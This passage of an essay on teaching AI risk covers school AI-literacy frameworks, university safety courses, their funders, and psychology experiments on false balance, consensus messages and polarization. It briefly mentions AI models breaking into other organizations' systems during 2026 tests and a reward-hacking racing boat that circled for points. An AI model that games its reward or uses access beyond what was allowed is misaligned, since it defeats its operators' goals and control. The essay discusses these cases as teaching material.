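The finding about misjudged expert opinion is probably the most useful one for AI. Climate teachers who misjudge it nearly always make scientists seem more divided than they are. AI teachers could err in either direction, by telling a class that experts expect extinction or that no serious expert worries about it. Before training AI teachers, it would make sense to ask them where they think the median expert estimate of the risk lies and how widely the estimates vary. This suggestion is an inference from climate teaching,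 but the question would be easy to add to a survey.

### What school frameworks say about AI risk

Most official work on AI in schools goes under the name of AI literacy. In June 2026, the European Commission and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, a voluntary framework for primary and secondary schools. More than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on a draft, according to Rowe (2026) in the same publication. They wanted something teachers could fit into existing subjects, so the framework does not propose a separate one.

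The AILit Framework consists of 19 competences, each with classroom activities at three levels. It covers present harms thoroughly. Pupils check a chatbot's restaurant tips against other sources, find out why facial recognition works better for some groups than for others, and compare the energy used to train an AI model with the energy a household uses. Older pupils study screenshots of chatbots to find features that keep people hooked, such as "streak" counts and overly agreeable replies.

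Misuse gets much less attention. One activity covers how people have used AI to spread disinformation and influence events, and another covers whether music that imitates a famous artist breaches copyright. None of the competences deals with AI-assisted cyberattacks or weapons.

No competence covers loss of control. The closest is in the part called "Manage AI", where pupils watch videos of self-driving cars and discuss when human judgement should override the algorithm. This is worth teaching, but it assumes that the override works, while loss of control is about what happens if it doesn't.

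Under the framework, pupils also learn that AI is a "non-human tool" without authentic understanding, and practise describing it without attributing human traits to it. There is good reason for this, since children easily come to think of a chatbot as a friend. But Field found that AI professionals are split over whether advanced AI is a tool or an agent, and the framework's description is close to the first view. Teachers can truthfully say that present systems are not human and that words like "wants" may mislead, but they should not let the class conclude that a tool cannot act against its owner's wishes. In the 2026 break-ins, AI models entered other organizations' systems, whether or not the models understood what they were doing.

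Another problem is that the items listed under knowledge include the statement that AI systems "should be understood, audited and regulated". Most people may agree with it, but it is a view about policy rather than a fact, and how far to regulate AI is an open question.

Teachers who want to go further could start from the framework's statement that some AI systems improve by trial and error in response to rewards. The racing boat that circled for points instead of finishing the race is an example that a twelve-year-old can understand. The class could then easily move on to what would happen if a much more capable system had a badly chosen reward.

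Leaving out loss of control looks a little like teaching microevolution without the origin of species, although the comparison is imperfect because experts dispute the danger of losing control of AI. There are also good reasons for a framework for six-year-olds to focus on the apps they use, but the omission is harder to defend for sixteen-year-olds who have read headlines about it.

England is writing AI into a compulsory curriculum. In November 2025 the minister Georgia Gould told Parliament that the computing curriculum would explicitly include AI and issues such as bias in technology (Gould, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The government asked BCS, the professional body for computing, to lead the drafting, according to Computing at School's *New computing curriculum will teach AI awareness and digital literacy* (2026). *The draft national curriculum in England* (2026) went out for public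 consultation on 30 November 2026.

The Department for Education announced in *Major National Curriculum overhaul* (2026) that pupils would learn to spot misinformation, understand bias, and recognize how algorithms and AI-generated content shape what they see, from the first years of primary school to age 16. These topics cover present harms, and misinformation also covers one kind of misuse. The detailed programmes for computing and citizenship may include topics that the press announcement doesn't mention. Citizenship will become compulsory from primary school and will include discussing issues respectfully and understanding different points of view, so it would be a natural place to discuss whether to slow AI down.

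England's relationships and health education covers some misuse of AI more directly. According to a summary for schools by the Breck Foundation, an online safety charity, pupils learn about deepfakes and their malicious uses, and about chatbots that offer fake intimacy or harmful advice.

Timing is a problem for any national curriculum. The National Centre for Computing Education's *Back to school 2026* (2026) gives September 2028 as the expected start for the new computing curriculum. By then the examples the curriculum's writers had in mind will be at least two years old. A curriculum that names principles, such as "systems can learn to satisfy a measure without doing what people wanted", will stay relevant longer than one that names products or current abilities.

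UNESCO's 2024 AI competency framework for students lists twelve competencies, including human agency, human accountability, and safe and responsible use. The framework for teachers lists fifteen. Human agency and human accountability come closest to addressing loss of control, because they concern people staying responsible for decisions they make with AI. But being responsible for a system does not guarantee being able to stop it.

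Experience AI, a programme of the Raspberry Pi Foundation and Google DeepMind, offers lessons labelled AI safety that cover personal data, media literacy and the responsible use of generative AI. "Safety" here means keeping pupils safe while they use AI, as in "internet safety". University courses called AI safety are more likely to cover whether developers can control the AI systems they build, so a parent who hears that a school teaches AI safety could reasonably expect either subject.

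### How well prepared are teachers?

AI changes faster than teacher training does. In the OECD's 2024 international survey, about a third of lower secondary teachers had used AI in their work. Among those who had not, roughly three-quarters said they lacked the knowledge and skills to teach with it. Teaching about AI risk is harder still, because a teacher can use a chatbot to plan lessons every day without knowing anything about expert forecasts or the limits of safety testing.

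Teacher training reflects this. England's National Centre for Computing Education runs a free three-hour online course for teachers of 11- to 14-year-olds on the fundamentals of AI and how to use generative AI safely in lessons. In the United States, the research organization RAND found that 48% of school districts had given teachers some training on AI by autumn 2024, about double the share a year earlier, but that figure could include districts that had held only a single session on writing prompts.

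Illinois teachers face AI and climate change at the same time. The state required schools to teach climate change from 2026. *Climate Change and AI in Illinois K-12 Classrooms*, by Lindgren, Rakisheva and Verschueren, reports a survey of teachers from late 2025. The teachers were engaged with both subjects and concerned about the implications, but had to decide for themselves how to bring either into the classroom. If the climate survey is any guide, teachers in that position will rely heavily on their own opinions.

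### University and open courses

Universities have more freedom than schools, and their courses devote far more of their content to severe risks. The courses differ mainly in what students have to do. Students can pass some by learning the arguments, while others require them to test one.

Stanford's CS120, Introduction to AI Safety, combines lectures and readings with weekly quizzes and group discussions. Students need no background in machine learning. Topics include robustness (whether a system still works in conditions it wasn't trained for), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and governance. Instructors can use quizzes to check whether students know what interpretability means or what Grace and colleagues found in their survey of researchers, but they have to leave open questions, such as how likely extinction is, to the discussions.

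Harvard's CS 2881, which the computer scientist Boaz Barak taught in autumn 2025, was more technical. Groups of students ran experiments related to the week's topic and published the results. This is a good way to handle dissent, because the results can contradict what the instructor expects. Barak also worked at OpenAI, so he had first-hand knowledge of the subject and an employer with a stake in it. That is not a reason to avoid the course, as long as students know about both.

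Princeton has taught AI safety as an advanced graduate topic, COS597Q. UC San Diego's 2025 course included a lecture on existential risk, meaning risks to humanity's survival or long-term future. A separate lecture lets students see how the subject differs from work on present failures, but it also makes it easy to treat the worst outcomes as unnecessary to the rest of the course.

At Berkeley, students can teach a course for credit with a faculty sponsor, and a student group uses this arrangement to teach an introduction to AI safety. The course is graded pass/fail, so a sceptic risks little by disagreeing with the organizers. But people who volunteer to teach AI safety are probably more worried than most, and so are people who sign up for it. A class like this may include nobody who thinks the danger is negligible, which would make it hard for even a fair-minded teacher to run a real debate.

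Textbooks vary similarly in how much attention they give AI risk. The standard introduction to AI, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, covers safety in part of a late chapter, alongside bias, surveillance, autonomous weapons and the future of work, so students may miss it if their lecturer runs out of time. Dan Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), which is free to read online, is a full textbook on the subject. It opens with catastrophic risks, which it divides into malicious use, competitive races, accidents in organizations and rogue AIs, and later covers safety engineering, fairness and governance. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which exists to reduce these risks, and the order of the chapters reflects that priority.

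BlueDot Impact, a London nonprofit, runs what are probably the best-known open courses. Its reading lists are public, and participants discuss them online in small groups with a facilitator. Courses cover technical safety, governance and strategy for advanced AI. They are meant to bring people into the field, so they ask participants to consider what they could contribute as well as what they think. That is legitimate for adults who applied for it, in the same way that a seminary can assume some interest in religion. It would be directive teaching if a school copied the same course for a compulsory class. (What such courses do to people's views and careers is a separate matter, which later sections take up.)

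Any of these courses could easily assign critics as required reading. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through society slowly, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it by fairly ordinary means. Pairing their essay with Hendrycks's first chapter would give students two serious positions that differ on facts as well as values. A good test of how a course treats dissent is whether a student could get full marks for defending Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

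### Who pays for the materials

Much of the money for teaching severe AI risk comes from philanthropists who are worried about it. The largest source is Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It has supported BlueDot and the Center for AI Safety, and has offered academics grants to develop university courses on subjects that matter for the long-term future.

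Critics say that this money makes a minority concern look like a mainstream academic field. In 2023 the Washington Post reported that wealthy donors, many of them connected with the effective altruism movement, were supporting AI safety clubs at leading universities. It quoted researchers who thought the clubs neglected harms that AI was already causing. The worry about funding has some force, because if one funder pays for the textbook, the course and the student club, a student may mistake them for three independent sources.

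Supporters can reply that somebody has to fund work on dangers from which no company profits, and that anyone can check the public reading lists for bias. They can also argue that the funder has no product to sell, although Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic weakens that argument.

AI companies' money goes mainly to training teachers to use AI. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a large union, announced a National Academy for AI Instruction with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers over five years. Google has a similar role in Experience AI. Technology companies also gave large donations to Code.org, the American nonprofit now called CodeAI, which supported work on the European Commission and OECD framework.

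The obvious criticism is that the companies are paying to acquire customers. Teachers who learn on one company's chatbot are likely to use it in class, and their pupils may go on using it for decades. The union replies that teachers will encounter these products anyway, that schools can't afford the training, and that it is better for a union to design the lessons than for the companies to do it alone. This is a decent answer for training in how to use the tools, but it is less convincing for lessons on whether the tools are dangerous, because the sponsor has an interest in the conclusion.

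A coal company that sponsors teaching materials wants people to think that coal is safe. An AI company's preference is less obvious. It may want people to think that its product is safe enough for children and also powerful enough to change the world, and a warning about extinction can advertise that power. Reviewers of company materials should therefore look for hype as well as reassurance.

The coal industry tried to influence schools. In 2011 the educational publisher Scholastic distributed lessons for nine- and ten-year-olds called *The United States of Energy*, which the American Coal Foundation had paid for. The lessons explained the advantages of coal but left out the damage from mining it and the greenhouse gases from burning it. Scholastic withdrew them after protests. What the lessons said about coal may have been accurate, so checking each fact would not have revealed what was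 missing.

In 2017 the Heartland Institute began mailing the book *Why Scientists Disagree About Global Warming* to science teachers across the United States, with plans to reach 200,000 of them. The institute is a think tank that rejects mainstream climate science and had earlier taken money from ExxonMobil. Its mailing presented a false balance to teachers, who often didn't know how strongly scientists agreed, as the climate survey had just shown. "When plastic companies write the lesson plans", a Grist article that the National Center for Science Education features on its website, suggests that such efforts continue in other industries.

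On present evidence, it would be unfair to say the same of the AI literacy frameworks. The OECD and Commission framework was developed with help from a nonprofit with industry donors, but it still covers bias, energy use, manipulative design and how companies deploy AI to serve their own interests. An industry that controlled the text would be unlikely to have kept the lesson on company interests. Loss of control may be missing for more ordinary reasons, such as the age of the pupils and the doubts of experts.

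The coal lessons suggest that before a school accepts free material, it should find out who paid for it and check whether it includes the main fact or argument that the funder would prefer pupils not to hear. In a company's training course, that might be the break-ins during tests of its own models. In a course funded by philanthropists worried about AI, it might be the median estimate of a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is slow, or Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. If the material omits it, a teacher can add it in ten minutes, as long as the funder's terms allow changes.

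## Experiments on balanced presentation, expert agreement and religious conflict

A teacher who adds a missing argument to a lesson has to decide how to present it. Quoting one expert on each side is easiest and seems fair. Psychologists have tested the effect of doing this by randomly assigning people to read different versions of the same information. Most participants were adults who read a short text online and answered questions straight afterwards, so a term of lessons could have a different effect.

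### One quote from each side

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether two opposing quotes could mislead people who knew exactly how expert opinion was divided. The first three experiments used film reviews. Nearly 800 American adults estimated the overall review scores of ten unnamed films, five that critics had mostly praised and five that had divided them. Everyone saw how many reviews of each film were positive, mixed or negative. Some people also read excerpts from the film's most positive and most negative reviews, labelled as such.

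People who read the two excerpts distinguished less sharply between good and mediocre films than people who saw only the counts. The differences were d = 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The largest effect came from the experiment in which people had to rate each excerpt and so could not skip it.

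In a fourth experiment, on economics, each of 393 people saw one statement on which a panel of leading American economists had voted. For example, 93% of the panel agreed and 2% disagreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars. The panel was split on whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, with 38% agreeing and 36% disagreeing. Some participants saw only the percentages, while others also read a comment from one economist on each side.

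The comments made people think that economists agreed less on the high-consensus issues, but had little effect on the divided issues. The comments also made people less likely to think that economists agreed enough on the high-consensus issues to guide government policy. The distortion was modest, accounting for about 3% of the variation in ratings that other factors left unexplained. Putting the percentages before the comments worked no better than putting them after.

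Koehler suggests several possible reasons. People may give a dissenter's quote too much weight even when they know it was chosen because it dissents. Two opposing quotes may also make people imagine two camps, which would pull their estimates towards an even split. To test this, Koehler proposes quoting experts in proportion to their numbers. For the carbon tax, that would mean quoting about 46 supporters for every opponent, which is impractical in a news article but easy to show in a chart.

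Imundo (2021), working with David Rapp, ran three experiments on climate change. Reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when the text also gave the consensus view. The effect was the same whether or not the contrarian was an expert. Some participants then read a weight-of-evidence statement emphasizing broad expert agreement. According to Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*, the statement reduced the weight they gave to the contrarians.

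Koehler's result is compatible with this because the two studies made different comparisons. Imundo and Rapp found that a weight-of-evidence statement helps people who read opposing views. Koehler's participants already had the best possible information of that kind, the actual numbers, and those who also read opposing quotes were still misled by them. So a teacher who has already shown a class a one-against-one debate on the causes of global warming should add the true split in expert opinion, but would have done better to leave out the debate.

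### Telling people that scientists agree

Other researchers have tested the weight-of-evidence statement on its own, usually the sentence that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused global warming is happening. The best-known account of how it works is the gateway belief model, which the psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed in 2015. It has four steps:

1. A person reads that 97% of climate scientists agree.
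2. The person's estimate of how many scientists agree goes up.
3. The higher estimate makes the person more convinced that warming is happening and that people cause it, and more worried about it.
4. These changes make the person more supportive of public action.

The model predicts that the effect will shrink at each step, because the sentence is about what scientists think and doesn't mention policy.

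van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019), in *The gateway belief model*, tested it on 6,301 Americans, using quotas to match the national population. Half read the 97% sentence and half sorted words instead. To hide the purpose, the researchers mixed in questions about drunk driving, the Apple Watch and the new Star Wars film. Everyone answered the climate questions both before and after. On average, readers of the sentence raised their estimate of scientific agreement by 16.8 percentage points, against 0.6 in the other group. Their support for action rose by 0.11 points on a seven-point scale, against 0.03.

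Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, gave the same kind of message to people on six continents. Their 10,527 participants included the control group and those who read a longer version. The table shows the effect of the 97% message in each study, as Cohen's d.

| Outcome | United States, 2019 | 27 countries, 2024 |
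|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Belief that warming is happening | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Belief that people cause it | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The effects in the second column are probably smaller partly because those participants had less to learn. Before reading anything, they put the agreement at 85% on average, compared with about 67% for the Americans in 2019. The researchers recruited mainly through social media, and 68% of their sample had a university degree, so the figures may not represent any of the 27 countries. The longer message added that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis, but it was no more effective than the short one.

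In both studies, people on the political right raised their estimates of scientific agreement somewhat more than people on the left, probably largely because they started lower. This is evidence against the fear that telling conservatives about the consensus will push them further from it.

Consensus messages have had different effects in other countries. *The Gateway Belief Model*, a replication with 1,506 people in China, found that they increased perceived agreement among scientists, belief in climate change and support for action. *What is the Impact of Consensus Messages in Germany?* found almost negligible effects on attitudes, which Tschötschel attributes mainly to Germans already being well informed and mostly supporting climate policy.

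Tschötschel also describes an experiment by Göbel and colleagues (2026) that is closer to a lesson, in which 943 Germans watched an educational video about climate change. Beforehand, one group read that 97% of scientists agree, another read a false figure of 55%, and a third read nothing. People who had read the true figure learned more from the video. Göbel and colleagues think knowing about the agreement may have led them to trust the video's scientific sources and engage with it more deeply. The false figure lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement, but these recovered once people saw the correct one. For a science teacher, the gain in learning is a better reason to open with the consensus than the tiny effect on support for policy.

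### The dispute over the causal chain

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, is the main critic of the gateway model. In *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, he reanalysed the data from the original 2015 experiment and found that people who had read the message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. He argued that the original paper had left out this result and that a badly specified statistical model had obscured it.

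In their 2019 experiment, which was partly a reply to earlier criticism, van der Linden and colleagues used a much larger sample and groups of equal size. They found significant differences on every measure, including support for action. This answers the complaint that the message changes only people's estimate of scientific agreement, but a rise of less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale may be too small to matter.

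It is harder to show that each step causes the next, because the researchers randomly assigned the message but not perceived agreement or worry. The message might make some readers take the whole subject more seriously, which could raise both their estimate of scientific agreement and their worry. The data would then look like a chain even if neither change had caused the other.

In the 2019 data, the path from the message to perceived agreement has a strength of 0.40, and the path from perceived agreement to support for action has a total strength of 0.10. Their product is 0.04, which, with two groups of equal size, corresponds to a gap of about 0.08 standard deviations between them. This is close to the 0.09 that the researchers measured directly, so the chain can account for nearly the whole effect. However, a shared cause could produce the same numbers.

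*Learning from and about scientists* reports an experiment with 2,545 people in which the message also changed what participants thought of climate scientists, especially of their skill. This change accounted for up to about 40% of the message's effect on belief in human-caused climate change.

A simpler objection is that participants who have just read "97%" will type 97 when asked for a percentage. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* addresses this by assuming that every answer at or near 97% came from memory or a wish to please. Even on that assumption, the message made people's estimates more accurate. People who answered exactly 97% had also changed their own beliefs slightly more than others, the opposite of what mere repetition would produce.

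Meta-analyses give similar results. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. Reading one message had an average effect of 0.55 on perceived agreement among scientists and 0.12 on belief in the facts, on a scale much like Cohen's d. In the newest meta-analysis, *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model*, Rode and colleagues (2025) pooled nine studies with 12,975 participants and concluded that the full model fits, with a significant increase in support for action. However, van der Linden is a co-author, seven of the nine studies come from the United States, and pooling cannot show the order of causes if the original studies could not.

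Većkalov and colleagues found weak evidence against any direct effect on support, but their margin of error runs from −0.03 to 0.08, so they can't rule out an effect nearly as large as the one in the 2019 experiment. The effect on support is probably either very small or zero. The dispute about the chain matters more to psychologists than to teachers, who can expect a single sentence to correct what students think scientists believe but to change students' own beliefs only a little.

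### Warning people about misleading arguments

Students will meet misleading arguments outside class even if their teacher leaves them out. Some researchers have therefore tried "inoculation", which means warning people about a misleading argument before they meet it, and often explaining what is wrong with it.

In 2017, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues tested whether warning people about a misleading argument could protect the message that 97% of climate scientists agree on human-caused warming. They showed about 2,000 Americans this message, a real website called the Oregon petition, or both. The petition lists more than 31,000 supposed scientists who reject human-caused warming. The 97% message alone raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by about 20 percentage points, and the petition alone lowered them by about 9. When people saw the message followed by the petition,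 the two effects cancelled out. A general warning that some groups use misleading tactics to suggest disagreement preserved a gain of about 6.5 points. A detailed warning explained that some signatures were fake, including Charles Darwin's and the Spice Girls', and that fewer than 1% of the signatories had a background in climate science. It preserved about 13 points, or two-thirds of the original gain.

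In the same year, John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker published experiments in which the warning did not mention climate change. It described how tobacco companies had used fake experts to suggest that scientists disagreed about smoking, and it protected readers when they later saw the petition. A warning about a technique is more useful to teachers than a warning about one website, because students can apply it to arguments that nobody predicted.

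Warning an audience about false balance may also work better than adding more speakers. In an experiment about vaccination, a warning given in advance reduced the damage done by a science denier, but having several advocates of vaccination speak alongside the denier did not. The participants were university students, so the result may not hold for people with less education.

ScienceUpFirst's *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* summarizes an experiment that tested climate messages against each other on about 13,000 Americans. The most successful message combined the scientific consensus with a warning about the fake debates that undermine it. The messages that worked moved attitudes by only 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations to environmental causes.

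Inoculation can make people distrust true information as well as false. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed studies of online games that teach people to spot fake news, and found that players had mostly become more suspicious of all headlines. A warning lesson should therefore include some surprising claims that are true, so that students learn to judge sources and not only to distrust them.

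### Presenting evolution as compatible with religion

Correcting a student's idea of what scientists think may not help if the student believes that agreeing with them means giving up belief in God. In a 2020 survey of American college biology students by Elizabeth Barnes, Sara Brownell and colleagues, about half thought that evolution implies atheism. Among very religious students, those who thought so were less likely to accept evolution.

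Barnes and Brownell, who study biology education, recommend practices to reduce the conflict students may feel between religion and evolution. Instructors acknowledge that some students may feel torn, say that a person can believe in God and accept evolution, and give examples of religious biologists. They also explain that science studies natural causes and can't determine whether a god exists. These practices don't change the biology being taught. Students still learn that humans and chimpanzees share ancestors, which contradicts a literal reading of Genesis.

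In an early test, the number of students who saw a conflict between religion and evolution fell by half after a two-week evolution module that discussed religion openly. But the study had no comparison group, and students may have guessed which answer their instructor hoped for.

Barnes and colleagues later ran a randomized trial with 2,623 undergraduates in 19 biology classes across several American states. Each student watched one of three short videos about evolution. One covered only the science. The other two added conflict-reducing practices, and the instructor identified as Christian in one and as not religious in the other. Students who watched either of these two videos perceived less conflict between religion and evolution, thought religion and evolution more compatible, and were more accepting of human evolution than students who watched the science-only video.

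For religious students, the Christian instructor and the non-religious one were equally effective. This is encouraging because many biology instructors are not religious, and they can reduce the conflict without sharing a student's faith. The instructor's religion made a difference only to atheist students, who came to see religion and evolution as more compatible when the instructor was Christian. Perhaps meeting a Christian who teaches evolution surprised them more than hearing a non-religious instructor say that such people exist. Atheist students' views matter too, since religious students may feel unwelcome in a biology class if classmates assume that believers can't be scientists.

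The trial concerns one short video, though, and a gain in acceptance straight after a video may fade.

One objection is that a teacher who declares religion and evolution compatible has taken a side in theology. Some believers and some atheists think the two are incompatible, and a public school should not tell either group that it is wrong about God. A California parent sued over a University of California website for teachers that said religion and evolution need not conflict, but the courts ruled that she lacked standing and dismissed the case. The teacher can avoid most of the problem by presenting the fact that many religious people accept evolution and letting students decide whether those people's views are consistent.

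### A debate and a chart of a hundred experts

People also respond to claims of expert agreement about AI, at least when the claims are favourable. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (*Science Communication*, 2026) reports two experiments in which such messages increased support for AI that serves social goals. A teacher who claimed that experts agree the risk of extinction is high, or agree that it is low, might well persuade a class of something false. The accurate counterpart to the statement that 97% of climate scientists agree is a description of how expert estimates of AI risk vary.

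Suppose a school invites two guests to discuss whether AI will cause human extinction or something similarly severe. One puts the chance at 1% and the other at 90%. Both are sincere and well informed, and each speaks for twenty minutes. Another class spends the same time on a chart showing the estimates of a hundred experts, each as a dot. The numbers below are invented, but they have the same median (5%) as the 2023 survey of AI researchers and nearly the same mean (about 16%).

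| Estimated chance | Number of experts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 15 |
| 1% | 15 |
| 2% | 10 |
| 5% | 20 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 20% | 10 |
| 30% | 5 |
| 50% | 8 |
| 80% | 3 |
| 90% | 4 |

Students at the debate would correctly learn that experts disagree. Koehler's economics experiment suggests that the debate would not exaggerate this disagreement much, because opposing comments hardly changed how people perceived issues on which experts were divided. The usual warning about false balance therefore applies only weakly here.

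But the debate could mislead students about where most experts stand. Koehler suspects that two opposing guests make people imagine two equal camps. If so, students may guess that the typical expert's estimate is near the middle, at about 45%. In the chart, only 15 of the 100 experts give an estimate that high. Three other experts are with the guest at 90%, while 30 are at 1% or below. The debate also leaves out the 40 experts between 5% and 20%, who take the danger seriously but don't expect it to happen.

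Replacing the guest who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% with one who puts it at 10% would not solve the problem, because students would then not hear from the minority who think catastrophe is likely. Any two guests would leave out much of the range of views.

The chart shows what experts estimate but not their reasons, and a row of dots can make guesses look like measurements. Researchers who answer a survey may also differ from those who ignore it. A teacher could address some of these problems by picking four or five dots from different parts of the chart and giving a short argument for each. The teacher could also add a weight-of-evidence statement such as "In 2023, half of the AI researchers who answered put the chance at 5% or less, and some put it far higher."

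No published experiment appears to have compared these two formats in teaching about AI risk, so the chart's advantage is inferred from studies of films, economics and climate change. A teacher could easily test it by assigning half of a year group at random to each format, then asking everyone to guess the experts' median estimate of the risk and how many experts in a hundred put it at 50% or more. Both questions have correct answers, so students would not score higher simply for becoming more or less afraid. A debate might still be better for teaching the arguments, and a class with time for two lessons could use both formats.

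Advance warnings need more care with AI than with climate change. A teacher can warn students about fake evidence on a settled question without being unfair. But the risk of extinction from AI is an open question, and warning students against the arguments that it is high, or against the arguments that it is low, would steer them toward one answer. It is safer to warn about techniques that either side can use, such as quoting one famous researcher as if he or she spoke for the field, or giving the mean risk estimate without the median because the mean is more frightening.

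The evolution trial may apply to students who feel that a lesson on AI attacks people like them. A girl who hopes to become a programmer, or whose father works at an AI company, could hear a lesson on loss of control as an accusation. The teacher can truthfully tell her that some of the people most worried about AI work on building it. A student who dislikes technology companies may assume that anyone who doubts the extinction forecasts is defending those companies, and should hear that some of the doubters campaign against other harms from AI. It is unknown whether such examples make students less defensive about AI. The evolution trial measured success by acceptance, which a study of these examples could not do.

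## Surveys of knowledge and political polarization

A student who feels that a lesson attacks people like them may use what they learn to defend their side. If many students do this, teaching more science could widen the disagreements it was meant to reduce. Two surveys of American adults seem to support this worry, though the researchers interpret the results cautiously.

### Adults who know more science disagree more

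Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. Participants also answered basic science questions, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, and solved maths problems. High scorers were very slightly less worried about climate change than low scorers, though they should have been more worried if people are unconcerned because they don't understand the science.

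The researchers then compared people with different worldviews. "Hierarchical individualists", who favour clear social ranks and dislike collective interference in people's decisions, gave climate change an average rating of 3.15. "Egalitarian communitarians", who favour equality and shared responsibility, gave it 7.4. Concern rose with test scores among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and fell among hierarchical individualists (−0.12), so the gap was widest among the people with the best scores. Ratings of nuclear power showed the same pattern.

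These correlations are small. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that is associated with the other, which is about 1% in each group. Most of the four-point gap is unrelated to how much science people know.

Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, examined whether beliefs on six topics were more polarized among people with more education. They used answers from the 2006 and 2010 General Social Survey, a large, representative survey of Americans. They measured education by a person's highest qualification, whether the person had taken science in both high school and college, and a science test. The table lists the measures associated with a wider gap in beliefs.

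| Subject | Wider gap between liberals and conservatives | Wider gap between religious liberals and fundamentalists |
|---|---|---|
| Stem cell research | All three measures | Qualifications, test score |
| Big Bang | Qualifications, science courses | Qualifications, science courses |
| Human evolution | All three measures | Qualifications, science courses |
| Climate change | Science courses, test score | None |
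| Nanotechnology | None | None |
| Genetically modified food | None | None |

The pattern appeared only for subjects that already divided Americans by politics or religion. Genetically modified food was controversial, but neither party had taken it up as an issue, and educated liberals and conservatives were no further apart on it than less educated ones. The climate result comes from only 141 people, though it agrees with Kahan's result from a much larger sample. On all six subjects, people who trusted the scientific community more were more likely to accept its findings.

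### Rival explanations

Kahan and colleagues think people reason in ways that protect their standing in a group, which psychologists call identity-protective reasoning. One person's belief about climate change has no effect on the climate, but they can lose friends over it. Kahan and colleagues imagine a worker at an Oklahoma oil refinery who admits to worrying about warming, and an English professor in Boston who calls it a hoax. Both would fit in better if they shared their coworkers' beliefs, and people who reason well are better at finding evidence for those beliefs. Kahan and colleagues call this interpretation provisional and ask for experiments to test it.

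Drummond and Fischhoff suggest that educated people may be too confident in their opinions, or may be more aware of which side their group has taken. Overconfidence would explain why earlier researchers also found a wider gap among people who only thought they knew a lot about science.

People's views can also diverge without motivated reasoning, if they start with different beliefs or trust different sources. Suppose Ann and Ben both think there is a 50% chance that humans are causing most of the warming, and a panel of scientists reports that they are. Ann thinks the panel would report this 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, so she should now be 90% sure. Ben thinks the panel would report it 90% of the time either way, because he believes its funding depends on it, so he should stay at 50%. A website then denies the claim. Ben thinks the site would deny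 it 10% of the time if it were true and 90% of the time if it were false, so he should drop to 10%. Ann thinks the site would deny it regardless, so she should stay at 90%. Both have followed the rules of probability. If educated people read more, they will hear from more of the sources they trust and may end up further apart.

A third explanation is selection into education. Conservatives who take college science may have differed from other conservatives before they enrolled, perhaps because their families talked more about politics. Education would then correlate with strong partisan views without causing them.

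All of these explanations predict that educated partisans will be further apart, so we cannot tell from the correlation which is right. Researchers can adjust for age, sex and race, but not for unmeasured differences. Drummond and Fischhoff leave open whether education causes any of the polarization. Assigning teaching at random would rule out selection, and curriculum reforms can come close to random assignment. Reforms that expanded evolution teaching had no detectable effect on students' later politics. It is harder to separate identity from trust, because either could make a sceptic dismiss a report. Researchers would have to change the social consequences of a belief, for example by having some people answer in private and others in front of friends.

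Some experimental evidence suggests that information does not usually backfire. Consensus messages, for instance, worked on conservatives as well as liberals. Ranney and Clark, in *Climate Change Conceptual Change*, found that scientific information changed people's attitudes to climate change, and saw no polarization in any of their studies. They object to drawing causal conclusions from the surveys, partly because hardly anyone surveyed knows how greenhouse gases warm the planet. A survey cannot show the effect of understanding this mechanism if almost nobody in the sample understands it.

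### Climate knowledge among adolescents

Stevenson, Peterson and colleagues (2014), in *Overcoming skepticism with education*, surveyed 378 pupils, mostly aged 11 to 14, in 24 classes in coastal North Carolina. The pupils answered 17 questions about climate change, others about their worldview, and two about whether they accepted that warming is happening and that humans cause it. The table gives acceptance, estimated from the researchers' statistical model, as a percentage of the highest possible score.

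| | Low climate knowledge | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communitarian pupils | 79% | 85% | 89% |
| Individualist pupils | 55% | 68% | 79% |

Acceptance rose with knowledge in both groups, but more steeply among individualists, so the gap shrank from about 24 points to 9. Stevenson and colleagues could not rule out that the remaining gap was due to chance, but that does not prove it had closed.

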